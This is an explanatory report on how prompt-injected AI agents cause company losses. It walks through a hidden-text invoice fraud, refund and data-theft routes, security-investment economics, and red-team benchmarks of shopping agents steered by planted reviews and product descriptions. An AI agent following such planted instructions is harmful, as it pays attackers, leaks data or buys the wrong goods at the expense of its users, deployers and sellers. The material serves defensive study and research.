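# Financial harm from manipulated AI agents: how attacks become company losses, and whether those losses drive spending on security

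## How a manipulated agent costs a company money

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, for example by sending an email, changing a customer's account or paying a bill. The term has no settled definition, but *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large AI laboratories, describes agents in much the same way. Companies now give agents jobs that once needed an employee with signing rights. Outsiders can sometimes manipulate an agent, meaning that they use text alone to make it act against the party it works for. The resulting losses are mostly of familiar kinds, such as a payment to the wrong bank account or a refund for goods that nobody returned. Some argue that a company that could lose money through its agents has more reason to secure them than a company whose chatbot merely embarrasses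 it.

### One invoice, from the text to the ledger

Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to handle supplier invoices. Every Friday, an employee sends it a single request to process the week's invoices. The model only produces text, so it cannot pay anybody itself. Ordinary software around the model carries out the actions. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, calls this software the agent wrapper. The wrapper sends the model the employee's request and a list of available tools with their descriptions. When the model needs a tool, it returns a tool call, which is text in a special format that names the tool. The wrapper runs the tool and passes the result back to the model without notifying the user. This cycle repeats until the model returns a normal reply.

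In the manufacturer's case, the agent's first tool call opens the mailbox and the second fetches a PDF invoice from a longtime supplier. The logo, the goods and the $48,000 total are correct, but a criminal with access to the supplier's email has added a sentence in white-on-white text that gives a new bank account and asks for payment the same day. A person looking at the invoice would see nothing odd, but the text-extraction software passes the hidden sentence to the model with everything else. The model then calls the tool that edits supplier records, followed by the payment tool. The wrapper runs both calls because the company has given the agent authority over both tools. (Authority here means what an agent may do without a person's approval, including how much it may spend.) The bank receives a valid order from its customer and carries it out.

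That evening the company's books show no loss, because its cash and the amount it owes suppliers have both fallen by $48,000. Some weeks later the real supplier asks for its money. The company puts the debt back on its books, asks the bank to recall the transfer, and records whatever it cannot recover as a loss.

Eftsure's *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money* outlines nearly the same sequence, with the instruction in the invoice's notes field. Eftsure sells payment security, and its illustration is not evidence of how often this happens. The tests in *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of defences, are better evidence that it can happen. An ordinary-looking bill carrying an attacker's request worked against several current models, including one that often resisted more elaborate attempts.

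The closest model for how a large loss from a manipulated agent would appear in a company's accounts is a fraud that didn't involve AI, because the entry would look the same if an agent had sent the money. In August 2024 the chemicals company Orion S.A. found that criminals had tricked an employee into sending them several wire transfers. In a regulatory filing, reproduced by Board Cybersecurity (2024), the company forecast a one-time pre-tax charge of about $60 million, assuming it recovered no more of the money. Rubber World's *Orion S.A. reports lower third quarter sales* lists a $42.5 million loss from "misappropriation of assets", or 72 cents a share, in a quarter that ended with a net loss of $20.2 million. Without the fraud, the quarter would have shown a profit.

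### Why the model follows the wrong text

Prompt injection is text written to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because language models don't distinguish between instructions and data, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A model receives one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next token. The employee's request and the supplier's PDF are both part of that sequence.

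His title compares prompt injection to an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Developers learned to prevent that attack with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never treats a visitor's input as a command. Language models have no equivalent. The security writers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, quoted in Willison (2025), describe how attackers can get around the obvious substitutes. If a developer puts markers around untrusted text, attackers can write the markers too. A developer can also train the model to rank some instructions above others, but attackers can then claim the higher rank. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix the problem, and OpenAI acknowledges the same possibility, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be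 fully solved*.

Defenses can still improve a great deal without solving the problem completely. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues recall that their earlier attacks worked well on smaller models such as GPT-4o, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune. They then set out to generate stranger strategies, unlike those in standard safety tests. Resistance to known attacks is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent will resist new ones.

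An attacker can deliver the text in two ways. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types it to the model, as a customer might in a support chat. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants it in material that the agent will read while working for somebody else, as with the invoice, and need not be present when the agent acts. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the failure as a mismatch of authority, in which text directs the system even though its source has no right to. Computer security has an older term, "confused deputy", for a privileged program that an outsider without those privileges tricks into acting for them. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Access checks do little to help because the invoice agent has permission to edit supplier records.

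### Error, manipulation and ordinary flaws

Agents can also lose people's money or data without an attacker. Rescorla uses "security" for cases with a malicious party and "safety" for the rest. One of his safety cases is an agent that tried to delete all the messages of the Meta employee using it. Schulhoff makes the same distinction in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, counting it as a security failure when an attacker tricks an agent into buying the wrong flight, but not when an agent hallucinates or makes an arithmetic mistake.

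Ordinary software flaws are a separate problem, because they do damage even when every model involved works properly. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, left a misconfigured database open to the internet. Willing (2026) reports in *When AI Agents Take Actions*, an article for the trade publication CX Today, that the database exposed millions of authentication tokens. An attacker could have used them to take over any agent's identity on the site without injecting a prompt.

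Real cases can mix these causes. Sander Schulhoff, who runs prompt-injection competitions, described one in *The coming AI security crisis (and what to do about it)*, a December 2025 episode of Lenny's Podcast. A website called MathGPT answered maths problems by having a model write code and then running it. Someone asked for code that would reveal the site's secrets and got its OpenAI key, which lets a program use OpenAI's models on the owner's account. The request was a direct injection, but it did harm only because the site ran the code on the same server as the application. An isolated container would have stopped it. Anyone adding up losses from manipulated agents has to judge the cause of each one case by case, because a ledger records only the amount lost.

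### Routes from attack to cost

A manipulated agent can pay out a company's money. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, describes how instructions in malicious websites led agents to make such payments. In retail, the loss can be a refund, and the attacker is often the customer. In *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, Zhang (2025) wrote 100 scripts for customers seeking refunds, rebookings and other concessions they aren't entitled to, across ten kinds of service. The sums may be small, but a successful script can work again for anyone who copies it.

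A manipulated agent that buys, sells or negotiates can lose a company money by accepting bad terms, even when every payment reaches the intended recipient. Payment safeguards are weak against this. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) examines Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which relies on cryptographically signed mandates. The signatures protect the execution of a purchase but not the reasoning that led to it, so a manipulated purchase can be valid under the protocol and still not be what the user wanted.

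When an agent leaks data, the company pays for it afterwards, in legal work, lost contracts and compensation. Schneier (2025), in *Abusing Notion's AI Agent for Data Theft*, describes an attack on the agent in Notion, a workspace application. The attackers used white text in a PDF to instruct the model to collect confidential data and send it to them. Schneier applies the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" test, under which an agent is open to this kind of theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a means of sending information out. The Frontier Model Forum reports a proposal to deny every agent at least one of these, and warns that this can make the agent less useful.

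A less obvious loss is a higher computing bill. Deployers commonly pay for hosted models by use, and an agent keeps calling tools until the model returns a final reply, so an instruction that keeps postponing the reply adds to the bill. A stolen API key can also add to it. The person who extracted MathGPT's key reported the problem, but a thief could have run up charges on the site's account.

Support agents can also hand over customers' accounts to attackers. Willing notes that companies now let these agents reset passwords and change contact details, and a well-made prompt might get an agent to skip an authentication step. She cites a projection that account takeovers would cost $17 billion in 2025, up from $13 billion in 2024. That total covers takeovers by every method and does not show how much of the loss involved agents.

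People outside the company may then bring their own claims, such as the customer whose account is gone or the supplier still waiting for $48,000. *Agents of Chaos*, which reports a live trial of agents with real tools in February 2026, treats responsibility for such downstream harm as unresolved.

Finally, the company has to find out what happened, often with the agent switched off and employees doing its work by hand. Willing notes that when an employee commits fraud, the log shows which user clicked which button and when, but for an agent it often shows only that the "System" executed a command, not why. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent's statement that it disclosed private data does not establish a leak. Their benchmark for tools that attack agents in order to test them, *GreyZone*, checks execution records and the state of the application instead. The clean-up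 is harder when an agent keeps notes between tasks. The Frontier Model Forum warns that such an agent can go on acting on a false premise long after the original source has gone, so deleting the invoice may not end the incident.

### Who is out of pocket

The manufacturer is the deployer, the company that puts an agent to work in its business or offers it to customers, and it loses money first. The bank might then recover part of the transfer or absorb some of the loss, and an insurer might reimburse the manufacturer. Meanwhile, the supplier, here the merchant, is still owed money it has earned. If a consumer's shopping agent had made the payment, the user would have lost money first.

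The developer, the company that trains and supplies the underlying model, is furthest from the loss, but it is the only one of these parties that can change how the model treats text. The Frontier Model Forum calls agent security a shared responsibility, in which developers keep working on prompt injection while deployers limit access and monitor for odd behaviour. Contracts, payment rules and court rulings determine how much of a loss moves from one party to another.

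### The claim about incentives

When companies first put language-model chatbots into their contact centres, Willing wrote in an article of February 2026, "the primary fear was reputational", because a bot might invent a policy or use foul language. Miguel Fornes, a security manager at the software company Surfshark, described the change since then to her as a leap "from content to consequence". Agents now issue refunds and reset passwords, so the worry is what they might do.

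Schulhoff draws the same contrast in his advice on Lenny's Podcast. He thinks a company whose chatbot only answers questions needs no special defence, because a visitor who coaxes hate speech out of it could get the same from ChatGPT. But badly secured agents might leak users' data or cost the company money.

Losses from manipulated agents may push companies to invest in agent security more than embarrassment over public chatbots does. A fraudulent payment has a date and an amount, and somebody has to explain it to the auditors, while the cost of a mocking screenshot is hard to estimate. But Willing reports fears and Schulhoff gives advice, and neither measured what companies spend. Both also give evidence against the claim. Willing finds many organisations rushing out agents with the loose security they used for informational bots. Schulhoff describes a typical security chief who is appalled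 when the company's model produces hate speech in a test, and buys guardrails (software that screens a model's inputs and outputs). Embarrassment prompts the spending in that case, even though Schulhoff thinks the product is useless. He adds that the leading laboratories have commercial reasons to put capability before security, since nobody will pay for a model that is "super secure but super dumb".

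How much a manipulated agent can cost a company depends on what the agent is allowed to do, not on who can talk to it. The manufacturer's invoice agent can lose $48,000 in an afternoon, though no member of the public ever chats with it. An airline's support agent talks to everyone and may also be able to refund fares. Contact with the public exposes an agent to more untrusted input, and so to more attempted attacks. David C suggests assuming the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. Schulhoff's reassurance about chatbots applies only if the bot can't act beyond the user's own affairs and has no access to anyone else's data. A help-page chatbot that gains a refund tool no longer meets those conditions, even though customers see the same chat window.

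## What economic theory predicts companies will spend on protection

A company that could lose $2 million through its refund agent has more reason to protect that agent than a chatbot that could cost it $100,000. It is less clear how much more the company should spend on the agent, or whether it should spend anything on the chatbot. The usual starting point is a 2002 model that weighs the cost of protection against the loss it prevents.

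### The Gordon-Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a firm deciding how much to add to the security it already has. They had customer lists and accounts-payable ledgers in mind, but the same reasoning applies to an agent with access to a company's money. The model has four quantities:

- v, the vulnerability, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more.
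- L, the potential loss, is the probability that anyone attacks, multiplied by the money the firm loses if the attack succeeds. An even chance of an attack that would cost $4 million gives an L of $2 million.
- z is the extra spending on protection.
- S(z, v) is the probability that an attack succeeds once the firm has spent z.

Gordon and Loeb place conditions on S. If nobody could breach a system before the spending, nobody can afterward, and spending nothing leaves the probability at v. Each additional dollar lowers the probability by less than the one before, and the probability approaches zero without reaching it. These conditions fit prompt injection fairly well. *SecPO* (2026) describes a way of training models to resist such attacks. Three strong attacks each succeeded at most 13.3% of the time against the resulting model, compared with up to 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign, an earlier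 defended model.

Without extra spending, the firm's expected loss is vL. Spending z reduces it to S(z, v)L, so the firm chooses z to maximise

(v − S(z, v))L − z

The first term is the reduction in expected loss, and the second is the cost of achieving it. The best z is the amount of spending at which the last dollar cuts the expected loss by one dollar. If even the first dollar cuts the expected loss by less than a dollar, the firm should spend nothing. The model assumes the firm is risk-neutral, meaning it considers a sure loss of $10,000 as bad as a one-in-ten chance of losing $100,000.

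The best-known result is a ceiling on spending. Gordon and Loeb studied two families of S. In the first, S = v/(αz + 1)^β, where α and β measure how much safety a dollar buys. Setting the saving from the last dollar equal to one dollar gives

z* = ((αβvL)^(1/(β+1)) − 1)/α

The best spending as a share of the expected loss, z*/(vL), can't exceed (β/(β+1))^(β+1), which is 25% when β is 1 and rises toward 1/e, or about 37%, as β grows. The second family, S = v^(αz+1), has the same 37% ceiling, but there a very vulnerable system is extremely expensive to protect, so the best spending rises with vulnerability at first and then falls. In one example where L is $400,000, extra protection is worth buying only if v is between roughly 0.1 and 0.7. A company that thinks its agent is nearly indefensible might therefore rationally spend little to defend it, even with a lot of money at stake.

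Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37% ceiling holds for every S that meets their conditions. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson showed that it doesn't, with cases where the optimal spending is close to 50% of the expected loss. If one technical condition on the smoothness of S is relaxed, optimal spending can approach 100%. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) credits Baryshnikov with a 2012 proof that the ceiling holds in general. Willemson's 50% cases meet all the original conditions, so Baryshnikov's proof must assume an additional condition.

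The model also assumes that attackers' behaviour is fixed. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who responds rationally, and the defender may then do best to spend as much as the entire potential loss. Agents are probably closer to this case, because attackers can adapt their scripts. The percentage is therefore less reliable than the prediction that, for a given vulnerability, a larger L justifies more spending. That prediction is the theory's main support for the claim about agents and chatbots.

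### A refund agent and a chatbot

An invented example shows how much the best level of spending depends on L, the loss from a successful attack. It uses the simplest curve, S = v/(αz + 1), with v = 0.1 and α = 0.00005 per dollar. With no spending on protection, an attack has a 10% chance of success, and the first $20,000 halves that chance. The best spending is (√(αvL) − 1)/α if L is above $200,000, and zero otherwise.

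| System | L for the company | Expected loss without spending | Best spending | Chance that an attack succeeds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent, company bears the whole loss | $2,000,000 | $200,000 | about $43,000 | 3.2% |
| Refund agent, company bears a quarter | $500,000 | $50,000 | about $11,600 | 6.3% |
| Chatbot that can only embarrass | $100,000 | $10,000 | nothing | 10% |
| Chatbot that can bring a large lawsuit | $5,000,000 | $500,000 | $80,000 | 2% |

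If the company bears the whole loss, it can justify spending about $43,000 to protect the refund agent. It can't justify spending anything on the ordinary chatbot, because the first dollar would save only 50 cents. Both results are consistent with the claim so far.

But suppose a successful attack on the chatbot would lead to a lawsuit costing $10 million, and there is a 50% chance that somebody tries one. L is then $5 million, and the chatbot justifies spending $80,000 on protection, nearly twice as much as the agent. Lost customers and legal fees count toward L in the same way as a stolen refund, so the claim is true only if agents have the larger L.

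### Withholding the agent or limiting it

Gordon and Loeb take the system as given, but a company also decides whether to deploy an agent and what powers to give it. Suppose the refund agent would save $90,000 in wages over the period in question. The best amount to spend on protection is about $43,000, which still leaves an expected loss of about $63,000. Together these come to about $106,000, which is more than the agent saves, so the company does better not to deploy it.

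The company could instead cap the agent's authority. If the software around the model limits total refunds and sends further requests to an employee, L might fall to $200,000. The formula then gives no extra spending on protection, and the expected loss is $20,000. The agent is worth having as long as the employee's time costs less than $70,000.

A cap lowers L because it limits how much an attacker can take, however clever the attacker's text is. It has to be built into the software that carries out the refunds, not written in the model's instructions. It also has to cover total refunds, because a limit on each refund does little if a thousand customers can copy the same message. *RATION* (2026) develops a more general version for agents, in which the level of acceptable risk determines access. The idea goes back to a 2004 report by JASON, a group that advises the US government on science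 and national security.

The company that capped its agent has a smaller expected loss than the one that spent $43,000, but its security budget did not increase. Testing the claim about incentives by comparing budgets would therefore miss that this company responded by capping its agent.

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) extends the Gordon-Loeb model so that a firm chooses its level of AI deployment and its security spending together. Wider deployment earns more, but it also gives attackers more ways in and more to damage. Choi considers firms whose controls lag behind their AI, so that they can get the full value of a more capable system only by giving it broader access and authority. If a breach would be costly enough, such a firm deploys AI less widely as the AI becomes more capable, until the AI is productive enough to outweigh the added risk. This effect disappears if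 the firm's controls let it use a capable system without giving that system broad authority.

In a numerical illustration, Choi ranks industries by IBM's figures for the average cost of a data breach in 2024, which was $6.08 million in financial services and $9.77 million in health care. The health care firm deploys AI about half as widely as the financial firm (1.00 against 1.84 in the model's units). It spends more on security for each unit of deployment but slightly less in total (1.00 against 1.07). These aren't estimates of what real companies do, and Choi notes that no dataset records how much authority firms give to more capable systems. Still, larger losses in the illustration lead the firm to use less AI rather than spend more on security in total, which fits poorly with the claim that losses drive security spending. There is some sign of this in practice. According to *SecPO*, the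 risk of prompt injection has held back the deployment of agents.

### Losses that fall on someone else

The second row of the table shows an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the party whose decision caused it. The agent and the attack are the same as in the first row, but customers, suppliers or banks bear three quarters of the loss. The company therefore spends $11,600 instead of $43,000, and an attack is twice as likely to succeed.

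The deployment decision changes too. The company's own costs are now less than half of the $90,000 that the agent saves, so it deploys the agent without a cap, even though the agent costs about $138,000 when everyone's losses are counted. Choi concludes more generally that a firm that doesn't bear the full cost of a breach deploys at least as much AI as is best for society, and often more. In Choi's illustration of a financial firm, if a breach costs outsiders as much as it costs the firm, a regulator who controls only deployment would cut deployment from 1.84 to 0.26.

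According to *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015), a company that counts outsiders' losses as well as its own should increase its security spending by no more than 37% of the outsiders' expected loss. In the example, that loss is $150,000 before any spending, so the increase could be up to $55,000. With the curve used here, the increase is about $32,000.

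Real gaps can be much wider. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the security engineer Ross Anderson retold an example from the economist Hal Varian. Computer users might happily pay $100 for software that protects them from attack, but would hardly pay $1 to stop attackers from using their machines against Amazon or Microsoft. A company whose hijacked agent sends fraudulent invoices to other firms is in much the same position. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds that a deployer's share of the harm can fall toward zero when liability is weak or when the harm is diffuse and slow to appear.

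Making the deployer pay for all the harm would close the gap in the example, but the developer and the makers of tools can also reduce the risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Steven Shavell's economic analysis of accident law to this situation. Under this analysis, liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. Where several parties can each reduce it, any party that escapes liability will invest too little in doing so.

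*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that making developers liable would change much. In its model, developer liability does not change anyone's safety investment or profits, because the developer recovers the cost by charging deployers higher fees. The analysis covers only fees that depend on the amount of text processed. A developer locked into a fixed price would have to absorb the cost or reduce the risk. The model also doesn't show how contracts and courts actually divide these losses.

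### Ruin, guesswork and shared flaws

A company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a start-up with $300,000 in assets runs the same refund agent and faces the same even chance of an attack that would cost $4 million. If the attack succeeds, the start-up goes bankrupt and others bear most of the loss. Its own L is only $150,000, so its optimal spending under the formula is zero. But a cautious owner might spend heavily to avoid bankruptcy. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses for this reason, and note that spending rises with aversion to risk. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that having the capital to cover an agent's failures will become a competitive advantage as customers start to buy guaranteed outcomes and not just agents.

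The probabilities are also guesswork. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that no simple procedure gives the probability of an attack or of its success. In the example, the best spending on the refund agent falls from $43,000 to about $8,300 if v is 0.02 instead of 0.1, and rises to about $89,500 if v is 0.3. A company that can't tell a 2% chance from a 30% chance could justify almost any budget between those two amounts. A page from the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2024), Gordon and Loeb's own school, says there is "no silver bullet" for finding the right amount and recommends the model as a framework. Laboratory attack rates help a little, but they usually measure how often a determined tester succeeds, not how often criminals will try.

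Many deployers rely on the same few AI models, so a new injection that works against one company's agent may work against thousands of others on the same day. The original Gordon-Loeb model leaves this out. It recommends the same spending whether such losses arrive one at a time or all at once, because each company's own expected loss is the same, but the difference matters to an insurer or payment network that has to cover them all. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) adapts the model to attacks that come in bursts, but a deployer still has little reason to count the damage to others. The economist Susan Athey described the result in a keynote abstract in the *Program* (2026) of WEIS, a workshop on the economics of information security, observing that hardly anyone disputes that systemic cyber risk is serious, yet firms and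 policymakers don't act accordingly.

### Losses nobody notices

Buyers can pay less for an insecure agent only if they detect its failures, and they have little reason to look for failures that won't soon cost them money. This weakens the hopeful argument that the market will take care of agent security. According to that argument, an agent that strangers can redirect is worth less to its buyer, so developers would either fix the problem or visibly fail.

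The $48,000 invoice fraud passes this test because the real supplier eventually asks for its money. The loss may not pass if an attacker steers the agent toward a supplier that charges 3% too much. The goods arrive and the invoices match the orders, so the company may be happy with its agent. It won't include an overcharge it hasn't noticed in its estimate of L, so the overcharge justifies no spending. Stolen customer data can go unnoticed for as long.

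A company may face more pressure to protect a public chatbot than an agent, because a screenshot of the chatbot insulting a customer reaches it within hours.

### British and American cash machines

The best-known historical evidence that who bears a loss affects how well a company prevents it comes from cash machines. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) compared how American and British banks handled disputed withdrawals. In the United States, a court accepted one customer's word over the bank's experts. The Federal Reserve then required banks to refund disputed transactions unless they could prove that the customer had committed fraud. British banks denied that their systems were ever at fault. They told customers who reported "phantom withdrawals" that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative must have robbed them.

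The British approach kept fraud losses off the banks' books, but it also prevented the banks from learning about the fraud. In Hastings, a bank clerk issued himself an extra card for a customer's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200 each. When she complained, the bank didn't believe her, and it discovered the thief only because he confessed. Without central records of complaints, banks couldn't look for patterns. In June 1992 a British minister claimed that errors affected at most two of the three million cash-machine transactions made each day. A lawsuit later pushed the estimate up to one in 34,000, and Anderson's guess was one in 10,000. The American rule invited some false claims, but these cost the average bank only about $15,000 a year.

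In the 2001 paper, Anderson also wrote that American banks spent less on security than European banks and suffered much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. A later paper by Anderson and Tyler Moore, quoted in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007), suggests moral hazard as the reason, since British bank staff knew that nobody would take complaints seriously and they became careless.

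The comparison has weaknesses. The 2001 paper gives no spending figures, the countries differed in other ways, and Anderson had advised the customers who were suing the British banks. The individual cases are more convincing because they show how a bank that could reject complaints missed thefts by its own staff. For AI agents, they suggest that a company able to push fraud losses onto customers may spend heavily on security and still protect those customers badly.

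Spending may also fail to buy protection because, as Anderson's 2001 paper argues, bad security products tend to drive out good ones when buyers can't tell them apart. Managers also choose big-name suppliers, even for products they know to be poor, because that makes them less likely to lose their jobs when something goes wrong. A security chief who buys useless guardrails after an embarrassing test has increased spending (z) without reducing the probability of a breach (S).

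## Experiments with agents that shop and pay

The Gordon-Loeb model depends on the probability that an attack succeeds, which most companies can only guess. Researchers have tried to measure this probability for shopping agents by giving them pretend money to spend in simulated shops and planting attacks where the agents will read them.

### Planted reviews in a simulated shop

In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built StakeBench, a test that runs on a working imitation of an online shop with search, reviews, a cart and a checkout. They wrote 22 attacks and adapted each to 12 kinds of product, for 264 cases. Thirteen of the 22 are indirect injections planted in product reviews, and the attacker can change only what a reviewer or seller could change on a real site. The other nine are direct injections, included mainly for comparison.

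The test covered two browser agents, which operate websites much as a person would. NanoBrowser uses separate modules for planning and navigation, while BrowserUse does everything in a single loop. Each ran on two models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. All four combinations attempted every case three times, for a total of 3,168 runs under attack. An attack counted as successful only if the agent met a condition set for that attack, such as completing the checkout in a purchase attack.

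Indirect attacks succeeded in 41.67% to 68.59% of runs, depending on the combination, and direct attacks in 76.85% to 92.28%. The table shows the overall rates for indirect attacks and the rates for five individual attacks, each run 36 times per combination.

| Attack planted in a review | NanoBrowser, GPT-5 | NanoBrowser, Gemini | BrowserUse, GPT-5 | BrowserUse, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All indirect attacks | 41.67% | 68.59% | 52.99% | 53.85% |
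| Buy the attacker's product instead | 83% | 64% | 100% | 64% |
| Send the order to the attacker's address | 0% | 83% | 3% | 83% |
| Post the user's personal details publicly | 0% | 44% | 0% | 28% |
| Cancel the purchase over a fake billing risk | 56% | 86% | 86% | 78% |
| Place three orders instead of one | 0% | 75% | 0% | 42% |

A company can't judge an agent by its model alone. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini raised the overall rate by 27 percentage points on NanoBrowser and by less than one on BrowserUse. The attacker's wording matters too, so testing only one version of an attack can make an agent look safer than it is. The delivery-address review in the table almost never worked on GPT-5 with BrowserUse, but a second review with a different story about delivery worked in 89% of runs.

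GPT-5 also judged the results. Human reviewers checked half the runs and agreed with its verdicts on attack success 91% of the time. This agreement is high enough for comparing large groups of runs, but individual cells in the table could be off by several points.

### Users, sellers and the platform

StakeBench also records whom each attack hurts. Attacks on users make the agent buy the wrong product, tamper with an order or publish private details. Attacks on sellers distort reviews and ratings, cancel sales or place duplicate orders. Attacks on the platform, the company that runs the shop, make the agent obey a fake platform notice, act without proper authorisation, skip a normal procedure or get stuck in a loop.

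Attacks on sellers succeeded most often, in 60% of runs on NanoBrowser and 57% on BrowserUse, while attacks on users succeeded in about half the runs on both. The platform figures of 48% and 46% are less informative because three of the four platform harms are extra labels on the same runs. Every indirect attack on a user or seller carries at least one of those labels by design, so the finding that platform harm is nearly universal follows from the definitions.

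These categories don't determine who loses money. StakeBench counts three orders instead of one as harm to the seller, but the user pays for all three until somebody sorts out the returns. It classes an agent buying a rival's product as harm to the user, although the original seller loses a sale.

The company that supplies the browser agent loses money only if users demand compensation or leave, so most of the harm is an externality for it. A business that used the same agent for its own purchasing would, like the user, bear the loss directly.

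### When the shopping still gets done

Attacks on users succeeded about half the time, but the judge marked the user's task as disrupted in only about 19% of those runs. Wang and colleagues call an attack that succeeds without disrupting the task "stealthy parasitism". A user who checks only that the order went through would not notice such an attack.

This result is partly due to how the researchers wrote the tasks. In one of the product-switching attacks, the user has told the agent that it may buy something else if the reviews recommend it, so the judge counted buying the attacker's product as completing the task. Some users might be happy with that purchase. The delivery attack is a clearer loss, because the user would get a confirmation for the right product but no parcel. On NanoBrowser with Gemini, this attack succeeded in 83% of runs, and the judge marked no runs as disrupted.

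In a follow-up test, the attack succeeded in 71% of runs on BrowserUse and 79% on NanoBrowser when the attacker's product was in the category the user wanted. When it was in a different category, the rates fell to 31% and 28%. The swaps that worked best are also the hardest to spot, because a slightly worse pair of headphones may never make the buyer suspicious, whereas a missing parcel leads to a complaint within days.

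The freedom that users give their agents also helps attackers. For one product-switching attack, removing the agent's permission to pay with saved account details lowered the success rate from 78% to 66%. Removing the suggestion that the user was short of time lowered it to 61%. But a shopping agent that can't pay is much less useful, so companies selling such agents have a commercial reason to allow payment despite the risk.

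Contradictory evidence on the page protected some agents. When the researchers paired a damning review with a high star rating, the attack's success rate against GPT-5 fell from 56% to 19%, but Gemini was just as easy to fool. An attacker would avoid the contradiction by choosing a rating that matched the review. Pictures can also mislead agents. In a small test with BrowserUse and GPT-5, the agent chose a 15-pack of Diet Pepsi in 10% of runs, and in 77% after the researchers added fake bestseller badges to the product photo.

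### What a signed mandate proves

When an agent buys something, the merchant and the payment companies need to know that its user agreed. The signed mandates in Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) record what the buyer authorised. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has one mandate for the purchase and another for the payment. With the buyer present, a purchase goes through five steps:

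1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant returns a signed copy of the checkout.
2. The agent prepares both mandates. Each contains a hash of the merchant's signed checkout, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the items or the price.
3. A screen that no language model controls shows the mandates to the buyer, who approves them.
4. The company that holds the buyer's payment details checks the payment mandate and releases a credential for that purchase.
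5. The merchant compares the purchase mandate with the checkout it signed, then takes payment.

If the buyer is away, the agent acts under a mandate the buyer gave earlier, which sets limits such as a budget or a list of approved merchants. The agent signs the final purchase with its own key, and the other parties check that the purchase is within those limits.

Mandates make it hard for anyone to change a purchase after approval, and either side can use them as evidence in a dispute over what an agent bought. But if a buyer authorises running shoes for up to $120 and a planted instruction steers the agent to a poor pair at $119, the purchase passes every check. The budget still limits the loss, as the cap did for the refund agent.

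*Whispers of Wealth*, a January 2026 red-team study in which researchers played the attacker to find weaknesses, tested this weak point. The researchers built an AP2 shopping agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. In ten ordinary trials, it ranked products sensibly. They then hid an instruction in one product's description, and the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials. In six of them, the ranking clearly contradicted the user's request. In ten more trials, the researchers posed as a malicious user and tried to get other customers' data, which the agent exposed twice.

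The product attack takes effect before the user signs the payment, but the study measured rankings, not unwanted purchases. In the version of AP2 it tested, the user reviews the cart before signing, so an attentive user could have refused. Each result also comes from only ten trials. Ten successes are compatible with a true rate as low as about 70%, and two successes with a rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. These ranges apply only to the one request and one model tested.

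Version 0.2 of AP2, released in April 2026, added a mode in which the agent buys while the user is away, so nobody looks at the cart. It also added defences against attackers who reuse old mandates. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) catalogued 48 threats to this version and rated eight as high-risk, including malicious text planted in what the agent reads before signing. They demonstrated all eight on their own test system because no complete public deployment of AP2 was available. Their ratings combine scores for severity and for features such as the agent's autonomy, but don't include an estimate of how often attacks will happen.

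*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) reports 14 vulnerabilities in version 0.2 of AP2, most of them bugs in the sample code for developers. Three come from the specification itself, which, according to the study, does not enforce limits on who can receive a payment. An attacker could exploit some of these flaws without manipulating a model.

### Paying the wrong seller, or paying too much

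*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) gives agents to both buyers and sellers, unlike StakeBench, where only the buyer has one. In this Microsoft simulation, customers' agents search for restaurants or contractors, question the businesses' agents about prices and services, and pay for an order. To test resistance to manipulation, the researchers gave some businesses descriptions containing fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or injected instructions.

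Claude Sonnet 4.5 was practically immune to the manipulation. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a manipulative business usually averaged less than one payment out of a possible three, although the strongest injection raised Gemini's average to 1.6 in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two smaller open models did much worse, and injections often diverted all their payments to the manipulative business.

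A seller could also win by answering quickly. Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. Even Sonnet 4.5, which best resisted deceptive text, chose the first offer every time in some conditions. A company whose agent behaves this way loses whatever a better, later offer would have saved, and its records would show no sign of an attack.

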